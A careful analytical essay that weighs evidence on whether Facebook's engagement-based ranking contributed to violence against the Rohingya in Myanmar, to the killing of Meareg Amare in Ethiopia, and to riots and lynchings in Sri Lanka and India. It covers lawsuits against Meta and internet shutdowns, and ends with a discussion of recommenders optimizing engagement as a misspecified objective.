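Many of the hateful posts came from military propaganda, but Facebook's ranking could still have shown them to more people than another feed would have. Amnesty International argues in its 2022 report that it did. Its researchers interviewed ten Rohingya activists and refugees and 12 other people, including former Meta employees and digital rights activists from Myanmar. They also analysed documents Frances Haugen had leaked. Meta said it could not answer questions about the period before 2017 because of ongoing lawsuits.

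### The evidence for amplification

Some of the testimony is better evidence about the supply of hateful posts than about how Facebook ordered them. Sawyeddollah, a young Rohingya activist, noticed far more hostility on Facebook after he added friends from other ethnic groups. He could have seen those friends' posts in a newest-first feed too. Mohamed Ayas, a schoolteacher, remembered living peacefully beside other groups until religious leaders and the government began spreading hatred on Facebook. But the violence of 2012 divided the same communities just as Facebook was arriving, so his account isn't enough to separate the effects of the two.

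It is also hard to tell how much the ranking helped the viral posts spread. Tun Lwin, a meteorologist with more than 1.5 million followers, called on the people of Myanmar to unite against a "common enemy" and secure the country's "west gate". By August 2018 the post had 47,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares. If one viewer in 20 reacted, about 940,000 people saw it, which is fewer than already followed him. The post could therefore have become this popular without any help from the ranking, but the same numbers are compatible with a large boost.

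Some of the very little evidence about Facebook's feed in Myanmar before 2017 comes from a failed attempt to calm tensions. After riots in Mandalay in 2014, Facebook supported a local campaign called Panzagar ("flower speech") by issuing stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could post under hateful material. According to Matt Schissler, an academic who worked in Yangon, the software counted each sticker as a sign that people enjoyed the post, so the stickers made hateful posts more popular. The activists who noticed this had no controlled comparison, but their account fits what Facebook has disclosed about its ranking, which rewarded comments whether they were friendly or critical.

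The people spreading the propaganda behaved as if engagement increased their reach. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher who worked in Yangon, studied pages that seemed to belong to the military or to Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist organisation. Amnesty International reports that these pages regularly used clickbait headlines and asked readers for likes and shares.

Other publishers were motivated by profit. In 2016 Facebook brought Instant Articles to Myanmar, a programme that displayed articles inside Facebook and paid their publishers from advertising revenue. Legitimate news organisations owned six of the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement in Myanmar in 2015, two in 2017 and none in 2018. A successful clickbait publisher could earn thousands of dollars a month, ten times the average salary. Rio said that many of these sites spread stories about Muslims hiding weapons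 in mosques, and that some of the owners were business people, including supporters of the civilian governing party.

Unlike the military, these owners would probably have published something else if hateful material had not made them money. This is the best evidence that Facebook increased the supply of anti-Rohingya material in Myanmar, and Kissane's essays also stress the payments. But a programme that pays for clicks rewards lurid stories even in a newest-first feed, though ranking would have increased the reward if it moved popular stories up. The website figures also measure engagement with everything the sites published, and public demand for stories about Muslim violence may have grown after Rohingya militants attacked security forces in October 2016.

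The most direct figure for a recommender in Myanmar comes from a 2020 internal Facebook document. Facebook found that more than 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, a monk famous for anti-Muslim campaigns, came from "chaining", in which software picks the next video and plays it automatically. If none of those viewers would have found the video otherwise, chaining more than tripled its views (1/0.30 ≈ 3.3). Facebook had banned Wirathu two years earlier, so its moderation had also failed.

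However, the same document attributes about half of the time people in Myanmar spent on Facebook videos to chaining. People may quickly leave videos they did not choose, so chaining's share of views could be higher than its share of time, and a video that got 70% of its views from chaining might be typical. The document therefore shows that Facebook's software spread an extremist's video, but not that it favoured him over other people. It also covers video suggestions three years after the expulsions, not how Facebook ranked the feed in 2017.

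Amnesty's evidence on the role of the feed itself comes mostly from documents about Facebook in general. A December 2019 memo mentions experiments in which the company stopped using predictions of what users would reshare, and its measures of both hate and misinformation improved. Other leaked tests had already found this for misinformation, but not for hate. The passage gives no figures and does not say where the experiments took place. The writer then asked what virality does in places where people are ready to believe the worst about vulnerable ethnic groups, and answered, "The honest answer is we don't know."

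Amnesty International is much more confident and states that the algorithms delivered incitement to the users most likely to act on it. But the ranking predicted who would click, comment or share, and a man who shares 50 posts about the Rohingya is not necessarily more likely to burn down a house than a neighbour who shares none.

### Warnings, and what they prove

Facebook received repeated warnings. In November 2012 Htaike Htaike Aung, who worked for a Myanmar technology charity, raised the problem of hate speech with the company's head of global public policy at a conference in Azerbaijan. In March 2015 Schissler gave a presentation at Facebook's headquarters. Over lunch afterwards, an employee asked him whether the platform could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and he said it was a real possibility. Two months later David Madden, who had founded a technology hub in Yangon, told headquarters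 staff that Facebook might play the role that radio had played in Rwanda.

These warnings matter when deciding how much to blame the company, but they are much weaker evidence of causation. Amnesty's conclusion that Meta "substantially contributed" to the abuses applies an OECD standard, under which a company contributes to an abuse if it does a substantial amount to cause, facilitate or incentivise it. The factors include how much the company raised the risk, how foreseeable the harm was and what the company did to reduce it. The first and last concern the company's effect on events, but foreseeability does not. A company that ignored ten warnings would be more blameworthy than one that ignored none, even if both had the same effect.

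The warnings were also mainly about hateful posts and Facebook's failure to deal with them. Madden told Amnesty that activists could see there was "a system to game", but they did not explicitly raise the dangers of Facebook's algorithms.

In November 2018, Facebook published an assessment of its effect on human rights in Myanmar, which it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR. BSR concluded that people were using the platform to incite violence, but that the relationship between posts and harm offline "is not fully understood". Critics complained that BSR had not examined Facebook's algorithms. Alongside the assessment, Facebook admitted that it had not done enough to stop other people from misusing the platform. The assessment and the admission therefore support the claim that Facebook's moderation was inadequate, but leave the effect of its ranking open.

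### Serrato's count of posts

Raymond Serrato charted activity on about 15,000 posts from a 55,000-member group of Ma Ba Tha supporters, providing some of the few numbers from the crisis itself. Interactions with the posts tripled on 24 and 25 August 2017.

A rise on the 24th does not necessarily show that the posts came before the Rohingya armed group's attacks in the early hours of the 25th. Facebook supplied the times of posts in UTC, which is six and a half hours behind Myanmar. Unless Serrato converted them, posts written just after the attacks would be dated the 24th.

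Democracy Reporting International's *Buddhist nationalists used Facebook to fuel hate speech in Myanmar* describes what appears to be the same data, with 14,720 posts from June 2016 to November 2017. Nearly 90% of them date from the last four months, which is more than 100 posts a day from August, compared with about four a day before. Part of the increase may come from how the researchers found the group. They looked in November 2017 at the groups Wirathu belonged to, so they would have been less likely to notice a group that had been busy in 2016 and then gone quiet.

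Most of the increase is probably real, but at first the violence must have led to the posts. A Rohingya armed group carried out the attacks of 25 August, and Buddhist nationalists' engagement with each other's posts did not cause those attacks. The posts that followed could have encouraged more violence during the weeks of army operations, but we cannot tell from these data whether they did.

Even a clear link from these posts to violence would not show that Facebook's ranking contributed. Total interactions equal the number of posts, times the average views per post, times the share of views that lead to an interaction. Ranking directly affects views. But interactions would also triple if members wrote three times as many posts and Facebook showed each one as widely as before, or if the same people saw the same number of posts and were angry enough to respond three times as often. The data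 include likes, comments and shares, but not views.

The data are better evidence of who supplied the posts. Only 1,684 accounts posted anything, about 3% of the members (Democracy Reporting International gives 0.03%, apparently a slip). Three or four members each posted up to 300 times a month, and the hourly pattern of posts looked to the researchers like an organised campaign. Such a campaign could have gone ahead however Facebook ranked posts.

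### The Mandalay riots and the block

In July 2014 a false rumour spread online that two Muslim tea shop owners in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee. Wirathu shared it on his Facebook page and added that "all Burmans must be ready". Two people died and at least 14 were injured in four days of violence. The authorities blocked Facebook in the city on the third day, reportedly after failing several times to reach the company.

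The case that Facebook helped start these riots is fairly strong. Wirathu, who had a large audience, spread a specific accusation against Muslims and told Buddhists to be ready, and violence between the two groups followed. But his followers could have seen his post even if Facebook had shown the newest posts first, and in a city such a rumour also spreads by phone and word of mouth.

The violence stopped soon after the block, but this is only weak evidence that the block worked, because riots usually end within days anyway as police arrive and people get tired or frightened. Suppose that a riot on its third day has a 50% chance of ending by the next day without a block, and a 75% chance with one if blocking works. Seeing the riot end after a block should then multiply anyone's odds that blocking works by 1.5 (0.75/0.50). Someone who started at even odds would move to 3 to 2, while a sceptic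 who started at 1 to 4 would move to 3 to 8 and still think that blocking probably doesn't work.

A study comparing many riots, some with blocks and some without, could provide better evidence. It would have to account for governments being more likely to block a platform when a riot is already severe, which would make blocks look less effective than they are. Even a perfect study would test only the effect of access to the platform, not the effect of ranking, because a block cuts people off from private messages, groups and any post explaining that the rumour is false, as well as from the ranked feed.

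The episode is also relevant to the moderation claim. As tensions rose, charity workers tried to warn Facebook through a private group the company had set up with activists, but got no response. When Schissler contacted the company about the block, it replied immediately.

### Rival explanations for 2017

The most important alternative explanation is that the army planned the violence. A centrally commanded campaign would explain the early troop build-up and the similar attacks on village after village, which would be surprising if rumours on Facebook had set off the violence. But planning is weaker evidence against a slower effect, in which years of online hatred persuaded the generals that the public would accept an expulsion, because they could have reached that judgment long before August.

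Discriminatory laws and earlier expulsions show that the state did not need a ranked feed to persecute the Rohingya. They do not explain why such a large campaign came in 2017 instead of 2007, and ranking does not explain the timing well, since Facebook had ranked its feed throughout its rise in Myanmar. The armed attacks of October 2016 and August 2017 explain it better, because they gave the army a reason or a pretext to act.

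The violence of 2012 is the closest we have to a comparison without Facebook. On 3 June, after reports that Muslim men had raped and murdered a Buddhist woman, a crowd of about 300 stopped a bus in Rakhine and beat ten Muslim passengers to death. Mass violence followed. The International Crisis Group noted inflammatory posts at the time but thought too few people were online for them to have been decisive. So civilians in Rakhine were capable of mass violence against Muslims when hardly any of them had a ranked feed. But we can't infer from this how many would have joined the army's campaign five years later without Facebook.

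The military and nationalist monks also spread their message through pamphlets, magazines, books, CDs, DVDs and sermons, according to Rio's *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence*. In November 2016, state media published an opinion piece that called the Rohingya "human fleas". Rio argues that Facebook gave the propagandists much greater reach and speed at almost no cost, and let them test messages and target particular audiences. Wirathu largely agreed, telling BuzzFeed in 2016 that without the internet, "not many people would know my opinion and messages like now".

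Most of these advantages come from having the platform at all. Even with a newest-first feed, a monk can publish instantly to hundreds of thousands of people. Ranking could have extended the reach of his most provocative posts and made it clearer to him which ones worked.

The shortage of moderators may explain much of the hatred people saw. In mid-2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin. One investigation found five in April 2018, for about 18 million users, although Facebook told American legislators two months later that it had added "dozens" over the previous two years. In June 2017 a visiting Facebook delegation told Rio that the company reviewed users' reports within six hours on average. Rio and colleagues tested this and found that the large majority of reports took more than 48 hours, if anyone reviewed them at all.

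A post that stays up for two days can reach many people however the feed is ranked. But moderation and ranking are linked, because ranking can promote a post only while it stays up, and promotion makes each hour of delay more harmful. Amnesty argues that moderation could never have been enough, because Facebook removes so little of the hate speech on its platform. Wirathu's video partly supports this, since Facebook's software was recommending it in 2020, after the company had banned him and hired more Burmese speakers.

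### Soldiers, civilians and the public

The case for an effect of ranking is weakest for soldiers, who were ordered to the villages regardless of what was in their feeds. Amnesty International sees the influence of anti-Rohingya ideology in cruelty that went beyond what clearing the villages required. On 26 August an infantryman posted to his 5,000 followers about "the danger of Muslim dogs". He could equally have picked up that language on Facebook or in his barracks. Soldiers ordered to clear a village can kill more or fewer people, so even a small effect of ranking on them could have led to more deaths. Researchers could look for such an effect by testing whether units that used Facebook more behaved worse.

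There is more evidence about civilians. Rio worried most about Facebook groups and pages for particular towns, where people spread rumours of imminent attacks by Muslims and made them believable by naming local landmarks. In September 2017, two chain messages circulated, one among Buddhists and one among Muslims, each warning that the other side planned violence on the anniversary of 9/11. Mobs then attacked a mosque and Muslim homes and shops in the towns of Magway and Taungdwingyi.

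This is one of the clearest links between Facebook and violence in Myanmar, but people sent the messages to each other through Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service, so the feed's ranking did not spread them. Rio suspected that the senders had found their targets in religious Facebook groups. If Facebook's suggestions helped those groups grow, a recommender may have contributed indirectly.

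In northern Rakhine, Facebook feeds full of hateful posts may have made some villagers more willing to join the soldiers' attacks. This is the most plausible way the ranking could have affected particular attacks, but no published study has tested it by comparing the feeds of villagers who joined and those who didn't.

The largest effect may have been on the wider public, because the feed reached millions of people who never attacked anyone. Rio described overwhelming public support for the army's use of force in 2017 and believes years of propaganda on Facebook helped create it. Amnesty International adds that hateful posts seemed to be everywhere, which made people feel that everyone agreed with them. Ranking could have strengthened that impression. If posts defending the Rohingya drew few reactions, they would have appeared lower in the feed, and readers with doubts would not have learned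 that other people shared them. That would fit how Michael, the aid worker, remembered the feed. But the threats against him followed an interview with a journalist, and fear of similar treatment would have kept many people quiet however posts were ranked.

Public support for the army had other causes. The militants' attacks were real, and the official page of Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's civilian leader, regularly showed photographs of villagers whom "extremist Bengali terrorists" had allegedly killed.

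It is also unclear whether the generals needed public support. They carried out the expulsions of the 1970s and 1990s without it, when the army ruled alone. In 2017 they shared power with an elected government, which might have objected if its voters had been appalled. Together, the military and Ma Ba Tha employed hundreds of people to spread propaganda on Facebook, so they evidently thought public opinion was worth influencing.

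On this evidence, the ranking probably increased exposure to hatred of the Rohingya, since it promoted posts that got comments and reactions of any kind, and moderators removed very little. It may well have hardened public opinion and drawn some civilians into the violence. But there is no good evidence that the campaign would have been called off or much smaller if Facebook had shown the newest posts first. Amnesty's conclusion is easier to defend as a judgment on everything the company did in Myanmar, including its payments to publishers and neglect of moderation, than as a judgment on the ranking.

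### The lawsuit against Meta

A trial might have given lawyers for the Rohingya access to records that could settle some of these questions. In 2021 a refugee sued Meta in California for at least $150 billion on behalf of other Rohingya. She had fled Myanmar after the military detained her father in 2012, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*, and a second refugee later joined the case. They argued that Facebook was a defective product whose 2009 algorithm promoted "toxic posts", and that the likes and comments on those posts encouraged users to write more of them.

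A district court dismissed the case because the refugees had sued too late. On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason, holding in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protected Meta. This American law stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and under the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions, recommending a post counts as publishing it. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, considered it a straightforward Section 230 case.

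The judges also wrote that Facebook's algorithm "did not materially contribute" to the posts. In this area of law, the phrase means that Facebook did not help to make the posts unlawful, which is not a finding about causation. Users wrote the posts, and the refugees had not plausibly alleged that the software treated posts against the Rohingya differently from other posts. An algorithm could triple the audience for a call to murder without "materially contributing" to it in this sense.

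The ruling describes the refugees' theory of how ranking might have promoted hatred. In its hypothetical example, a user posts a recipe for Rohingya fish curry and then a conspiracy theory about the Rohingya. The second post gets more reactions, so Facebook shows it to more people, and the user learns to write more like it. At that stage of a case, judges accept plausible allegations as true, so the refugees did not have to prove their theory and Meta did not have to rebut it.

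All three judges thought that their court had interpreted Section 230 too broadly. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, wrote that she would not extend the protection to recommendations if earlier decisions did not bind her. In May the refugees asked for a rehearing before 11 judges, as MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations* reported. *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026) reported that Meta opposed the request. The Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026), dated 1 November, lists only cases that the court has agreed to rehear. This case is not on the list, which indicates that the court had not granted the request by then, though it may have either refused it or not yet decided.

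Neither American court decided whether Facebook or its ranking had harmed the refugees, and the World Court did not address the effect of ranking in its 2026 judgment. Even if a rehearing removed Meta's protection, the refugees would still have to overcome the time limit that ended their case in the district court, and then prove that Facebook's design had contributed to their own losses. That proof could be especially hard for the first plaintiff, because the military detained her father when few people in Myanmar were online.

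## Ethiopia, Sri Lanka and India

Rohingya refugees sued Meta over years of hateful posts about their people. Another lawsuit against the company, in Kenya, begins with posts about Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed in Bahir Dar, Ethiopia, in 2021.

### The killing of Meareg Amare

In November 2020 war broke out between Ethiopia's federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that ran the northern region of Tigray. The war lasted two years and may have killed up to 600,000 civilians, according to Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023). Meareg was Tigrayan, but he lived in the neighbouring Amhara region, whose forces fought on the government's side.

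On 9 October 2021 an anonymous Facebook page called "BDU Staff", with more than 50,000 followers, posted a photograph of Meareg Amare. It claimed that he was hiding at Bahir Dar University, where he worked, and had carried out "abuses". A second post the next day named his neighbourhood and accused him of helping with massacres and stealing huge sums. Commenters called him a snake. Some complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged readers to go to his house. On 3 November a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him outside his house.

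His son, Abrham Meareg, was not there, but neighbours told him that the killers kept referring to the Facebook post while people tried to give first aid. Police told the victim's widow that the attackers had called him "junta", a word for TPLF supporters that commenters had also used. This is weak evidence, since the prime minister had popularised the word and people used it in ordinary conversation. The neighbours' account is much better evidence, although it is second-hand and comes from a man who is suing Meta.

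General hate speech might make many people slightly more willing to attack any Tigrayan, an effect that only statistics could reveal, but a post that names a victim can be checked against what happened to that person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 Tigrayans lived in the city and attackers killed ten of them in the month after the posts. A Tigrayan chosen at random would have had a 0.2% chance of being killed, so coincidence is a poor explanation for the death of the man the page had named. The posts also gave attackers practical help by showing his face and identifying his workplace and neighbourhood.

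A better alternative explanation is that the posts and the killing had a common cause. Whoever ran the page was hostile to Meareg, and enemies at the university would have known where to find him without Facebook. The posts called him a corrupt property owner, and Amhara militants took over the family's house after his death, so somebody may have wanted the house. Shipton, a lawyer for the campaign group Global Witness, wrote in *Courts push back on Meta's legal strategy* that the killers wore special forces uniforms. If they belonged to such a force, they could have got his name from an informer. The war may also explain the timing, because Tigrayan forces were advancing and the government declared a state of emergency on 2 November, the day before the killing.

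If the neighbours remembered correctly, the killers cited the post, and none of these explanations accounts for that. The posts probably contributed to Meareg's death, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence linking Facebook to any single killing in Myanmar.

Amnesty International describes a second killing with a weaker link to Facebook. In December 2020 a Facebook news page listed Itsay Assefa, a Tigrayan businessman, and eight other people as supporters of a rebel group. About two years later militiamen killed Itsay and one of his sons, and relatives said the killers repeated the accusations from Facebook. Other events in those two years could have led to the killings. Amnesty chose its cases from among people who had come to harm, so it would be useful to know what happened to the other eight. To learn how dangerous such posts are, researchers would need to follow everyone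 a page had named and compare them with similar people it had not named.

### What Facebook did about the posts

Abrham began reporting the posts on 14 October. He told Goldberg (2026), in *Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'*, that Facebook replied on 11 November, eight days after the killing, and said the posts broke its rules. Local organisations that Meta had recruited as "trusted partners" had also flagged the posts in October, through a special channel and in two video meetings, but Meta agreed only to monitor the posts. By Abrham's account, one post stayed up until December 2022.

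Meta's contractor in Nairobi employed about 25 people to moderate posts from Ethiopia, a country of some 117 million. In a 2021 internal document, Facebook rated the risk of violence in Ethiopia as "dire" and its own capacity to respond there as zero out of three. Meta told Amnesty that it fundamentally disagreed with the findings of Amnesty's report, and said it had invested more in detection software and Ethiopian staff since 2021.

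The moderation failure is therefore clear, but whether prompt removal would have saved Meareg depends on when his killers saw the posts. If they read them in the first five days, before Abrham's first report, removal on 14 October would have come too late to stop them learning Meareg's name. Commenters would still have had three fewer weeks to urge people to act.

### Whether ranking spread the posts

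Foxglove, the campaign group supporting the lawsuit, states in *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* that Facebook promoted the posts "via its profit-maximising algorithm". The public evidence for this is indirect and consists mostly of internal documents about how Facebook ranked posts in general.

One of these documents gives the weights for late 2020, when a comment was worth 15 points and a reshare 1.5. Posts that started an argument would have scored well under those weights. According to Goldberg, other users rushed to deny the accusations against Meareg, and any who did so in the comments would also have raised the post's score.

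Another document describes a 2019 experiment in which Facebook limited how far posts could travel along a chain of reshares. The employee who ran it reported that the limit reduced several harms, including calls to violence, but also lowered the company's engagement metric. This supports the amplification claim for that type of post, but it is unclear which limits applied in Bahir Dar in October 2021. An employee had written months earlier that Facebook was already demoting distant reshares in Ethiopia. Yet Meta listed a limit on heavily reshared posts among its measures for the country in a public statement on 9 November, six days after the killing.

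No published data show how many people saw the posts about Meareg or how they came across them. The page's followers could have seen the posts in a newest-first feed, anyone could have received a link in a private message, and the killers might have looked at the page every day.

Even proof that ranking doubled the posts' audience would not show that it caused the murder, because a few readers are enough to commit one. Suppose that 20 people in the city would kill Meareg if they saw the posts, and that each had a 10% chance of seeing them in a newest-first feed and a 20% chance in a ranked one. Ranking would raise the chance that at least one of them saw the posts only from 88% to 99%. If there were just one such person, the chance would double, from 10% to 20%. The proportional increase is therefore smaller when there are more potential killers, and Bahir Dar in the autumn of 2021 may have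 been closer to having many than few.

Investigators would need Facebook's viewing records for the two posts and the names of the killers to check whether those men had seen the posts in their feeds and, if so, whether the posts would have appeared near the top without engagement ranking.

### The lawsuit in Kenya

Abrham filed the case in Nairobi on 14 December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty employee whom Facebook users had falsely called a TPLF agent, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. Amnesty International is an interested party in the case. The petitioners want an apology, more moderators and a fund of roughly $2 billion for victims of violence incited on Facebook. They also ask the court to make Meta change how it ranks content. Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case* suggests that Meta start with the emergency measures it used after the attack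 on the US Capitol in January 2021.

Meta argued that it is not registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms of service send such disputes to American courts. The High Court rejected this argument on 3 April 2025. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the court found it had jurisdiction because a centre in Nairobi was reviewing Facebook posts when the petitioners filed the case. The judge also found the issues important enough for a bench of several judges.

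Meta appealed, and in mid-October 2026 the petitioners were still waiting for the Court of Appeal's decision. Nearly four years after the filing, no court had heard the merits of the case. The High Court had scheduled a hearing for 12 November on the petitioners' request to add new evidence, which Meta opposed.

The 2025 ruling decides only where people can sue Meta. But the case could go further than the Rohingya lawsuit did, because the American law that protected Meta in California does not bind Kenyan judges. If they order the company to disclose who saw the posts and how the posts reached them, the public could learn for the first time how much Facebook's ranking contributed to the spread of a post that preceded a murder.

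### The wider war in Ethiopia

The case that ranking caused violence is weaker for the Tigray war as a whole. Fewer than one in ten Ethiopians use Facebook, and the government cut Tigray's internet and phone lines the day after it announced its offensive. Much of the killing therefore took place where hardly anyone could use Facebook, although soldiers and militiamen from other regions might have seen hateful posts before they arrived.

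Powerful people also supplied a good deal of the hostility. In July 2021 the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer" in a post that users shared more than 8,000 times. He had 4.5 million followers by 2023, so his posts would have had a large audience however Facebook ranked them. In October 2021 Dejene Assefa, an activist with more than 120,000 followers, told Ethiopians that the war was with "your neighbour", in a post that got about 2,000 reactions and 900 shares before Facebook removed it.

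Several Tigrayans told Amnesty that colleagues and neighbours changed their behaviour as such posts spread. The journalist Lucy Kassa believed that activists' posts were the reason people reported Tigrayan neighbours to the police. But police were already rounding up Tigrayans, which would also have encouraged informers. A UN commission of experts concluded in 2023 that hate speech, particularly online, had stoked tensions and made people targets of incitement. Like the UN mission on Myanmar, it called for further investigation of how far such speech had contributed to the violence.

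### The Sri Lankan riots and Facebook's apology

The posts before Sri Lanka's anti-Muslim riots of March 2018 singled out a town and its Muslim shopkeepers. Taub and Fisher (2018) reconstructed the events for the New York Times in *Where Countries Are Tinderboxes and Facebook Is a Match*. A rumour had spread on Facebook that Muslims were secretly sterilising the mostly Buddhist Sinhalese majority. In late February a customer at a Muslim family's restaurant in the town of Ampara found a lump in his food and accused the staff of adding sterilisation pills. The man at the till, who spoke little Sinhala, seemed to agree. A crowd beat him and wrecked the restaurant, and a video of his supposed confession went viral.

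A few days later a Sinhalese lorry driver died near Kandy after several Muslim men had beaten him in a traffic dispute. Amith Weerasinghe, a Sinhalese extremist, posted a video of himself walking through the nearby town of Digana, complaining that Muslims owned too many of its shops and urging Sinhalese to take the town back. Researchers reported the video to Facebook, but it stayed up. Mobs then burned mosques, homes and shops in the district for several days, and at least two people died.

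The video identified a place and a target, and violence followed there, so it is closer to the posts about Meareg than to general hate speech. However, local people did not need Facebook to hear about the driver's death. Mobs had attacked Muslims in Sri Lanka in 1915 and in 2014, when a riot followed a monk's speech at a rally. Reuters reported in 2018 that witnesses also accused police officers and politicians of joining the attacks in Kandy.

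Taub and Fisher blamed the feed for promoting whatever provoked a reaction, but they had no differently ranked feed to compare it with. The best evidence about ranking in Sri Lanka is still the Facebook employee's remark that demoting distant reshares there had reduced inflammatory content, but that remark was not about the riots.

On 7 March the government blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and other services for about a week. The violence subsided, but the government had also declared a state of emergency, imposed a curfew and sent in troops. Any of these measures could have ended the riots. People could also get round the block with software that hid their location.

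Facebook hired the consultancy Article One to assess its effect on human rights in Sri Lanka and published a summary in May 2020. Bloomberg reported in *Facebook Apologizes for Role in Sri Lankan Violence* (2020) that the consultants thought hate speech and rumours on the platform "may have led" to violence. Facebook replied that it deplored the "misuse" of its platform and apologised for "the very real human rights impacts that resulted".

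In its apology, Facebook accepts that posts on its platform led to real harm, with less hedging than in the assessment. This is an important concession about the effect of the posts, and it is consistent with the moderation claim. Facebook admits nothing about ranking, since "misuse" refers to what users did. An apology is also weak evidence of how large an effect was, because a company may apologise to repair its reputation without having measured anything.

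### WhatsApp rumours in India

Facebook's test account in Kerala showed how quickly recommendations could fill a new user's feed with nationalist posts. But India's best-known killings linked to social media followed rumours on WhatsApp, which Facebook also owns. WhatsApp displays the messages in a chat in the order they arrive, and its encryption prevents the company from reading them, so no algorithm chose which rumours to promote.

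In 2017 and 2018 people across India forwarded warnings that gangs were kidnapping children. One popular video seemed to show a man on a motorcycle snatching a child from the street. It came from a child-safety campaign in Pakistan, and someone had cut the ending, which revealed that the kidnapping was staged. On 1 July 2018 a mob in Rainpada, a village in Maharashtra, mistook five men from a nomadic community for kidnappers and beat them to death. The data journalism site IndiaSpend counted 33 deaths in 69 mob attacks over such rumours between January 2017 and early July 2018.

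These cases show that a rumour can spread widely and precede killings without engagement ranking. People forwarded what alarmed them. The lynchings therefore weaken any argument that infers an algorithm's influence from a post going viral before an attack. A ranked feed might still have spread the same rumours further, so the lynchings do not show that ranking is harmless.

The violence also had causes besides the rumours. Panics about child-snatchers are much older than WhatsApp, and many of the victims were strangers in places where people had little trust in the police. Banaji and Bhat (2019) argued in *WhatsApp Vigilantes* that people shared much of the misinformation linked to mob violence because of prejudice against minorities and other marginalised groups, rather than ignorance of technology.

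In July 2018 WhatsApp limited Indian users to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. It extended the limit worldwide in January 2019 and reported that forwarding had fallen by about 25%. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat for messages that had already been through a chain of five or more forwards, and it then reported a 70% fall in the number of such messages. Neither figure measures whether the limits prevented any attacks.

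A forwarding limit can slow a rumour without stopping it. Suppose each chat that receives a rumour passes it on to three others. In the fifth round, it reaches 243 new chats. If a limit cuts the average to two, the fifth round reaches only 32, but the eighth reaches 256. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) ran simulations based on data from public WhatsApp groups and found that limits delayed messages considerably but did not stop highly viral ones. A delay can still save lives if it gives the police time to reach a village or correct a rumour.

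### Whether internet shutdowns reduce violence

Governments that fear riots often cut off the internet. In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, Rydzak (2019) used daily data on thousands of protests across India in 2016 and found that violent protest tended to increase during shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful protest was unclear. Rydzak's explanation is that a peaceful march needs organisers who can tell people where to go and how to behave, whereas a riot needs much less coordination.

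Officials order shutdowns when they expect trouble, which could produce the same pattern even if shutdowns had no effect. Daily data help by showing whether violence rose before or after the internet went off, but officials may know a riot is coming before it appears in any data.

Shutdowns can also change where and how violence happens. Hassanpour (2014) found in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* that protest in Cairo spread from the central square to many parts of the city during Egypt's shutdown of 28 January 2011. In Syria, Gohdes (2015) found in *Pulling the Plug* that government forces killed more people around the time of nationwide network outages. In *Repression Technology* (2020), Gohdes found that the Syrian government's killings were more targeted and less indiscriminate where people had internet access.

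The evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that cutting off the internet generally reduces violence. But most of it concerns protests and state repression, and a mob acting on a false rumour might respond differently. A shutdown also cuts off calls for help, and in Tigray aid organisations reported that it made the effects of the fighting hard to assess. All these studies test the effect of having internet access rather than the effect of how platforms rank posts.

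### The Johor firebombing

The attack on a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, is a recent example of how easily someone can now invent a provocation. In the early hours of 13 October 2026, attackers threw Molotov cocktails at the settlement, starting small fires along its fences but injuring nobody. Police suspect that two viral clips triggered the attack. The clips seemed to show Rohingya youths challenging local Malays to a street fight. A Rohingya man told police that strangers had used his photograph without permission to make the videos, according to AsiaOne's *Molotov cocktail attack on Johor Rohingya settlement linked to provocative viral clip* (2026).

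New Mandala describes the clips as part of a months-long campaign of AI-generated videos. The police statement did not mention AI, so it is uncertain whether these two clips were part of that campaign. If they were, AI made the provocation easier to produce, which affects the supply of inciting material rather than how it is ranked. No public evidence shows how the clips reached the attackers.

Police arrested 13 local men within a week, according to The Star's *Johor cops arrest 13 for allegedly firebombing Rohingya settlement* (2026). AsiaOne's *4 men claim trial over Molotov cocktail attack on Rohingya settlement* (2026) reported that four men pleaded not guilty to mischief by fire on 29 October. If prosecutors examine the phones of those responsible, they may be able to establish whether the attackers saw the clips beforehand, and whether a feed recommended the clips or a friend sent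 them.

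## What the cases show about badly chosen objectives

Objective misspecification means giving a system a measurable target that differs from what its designers want, so that pursuing the target does harm. Predicted engagement is an obvious candidate because people click and comment for many reasons, including to object to a post.

Recent research gives some idea of the gap between what people engage with and what they want. Meta (2026) asked people watching Reels, Facebook's short videos, how well each video matched their interests. When Meta's existing rules predicted a match, they were right only 48.3% of the time. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave participants one minute to use a mock feed of eight posts, then had them divide ten coins among the posts according to how much similar material they wanted in an ideal feed. It counted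 a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave it at most one coin. Neither measure is perfect, since people may click in haste and hand out coins to look respectable.

Closing that gap would not necessarily protect the public. Stray and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that recommenders affect users, people who write posts, platforms and non-users, whose values can conflict. A feed could give every user what they asked for and still endanger a minority who don't use the app. Engagement may also have been a poor measure of what Facebook wanted, since its advertising revenue rose when it turned off ranking for some users in 2018.

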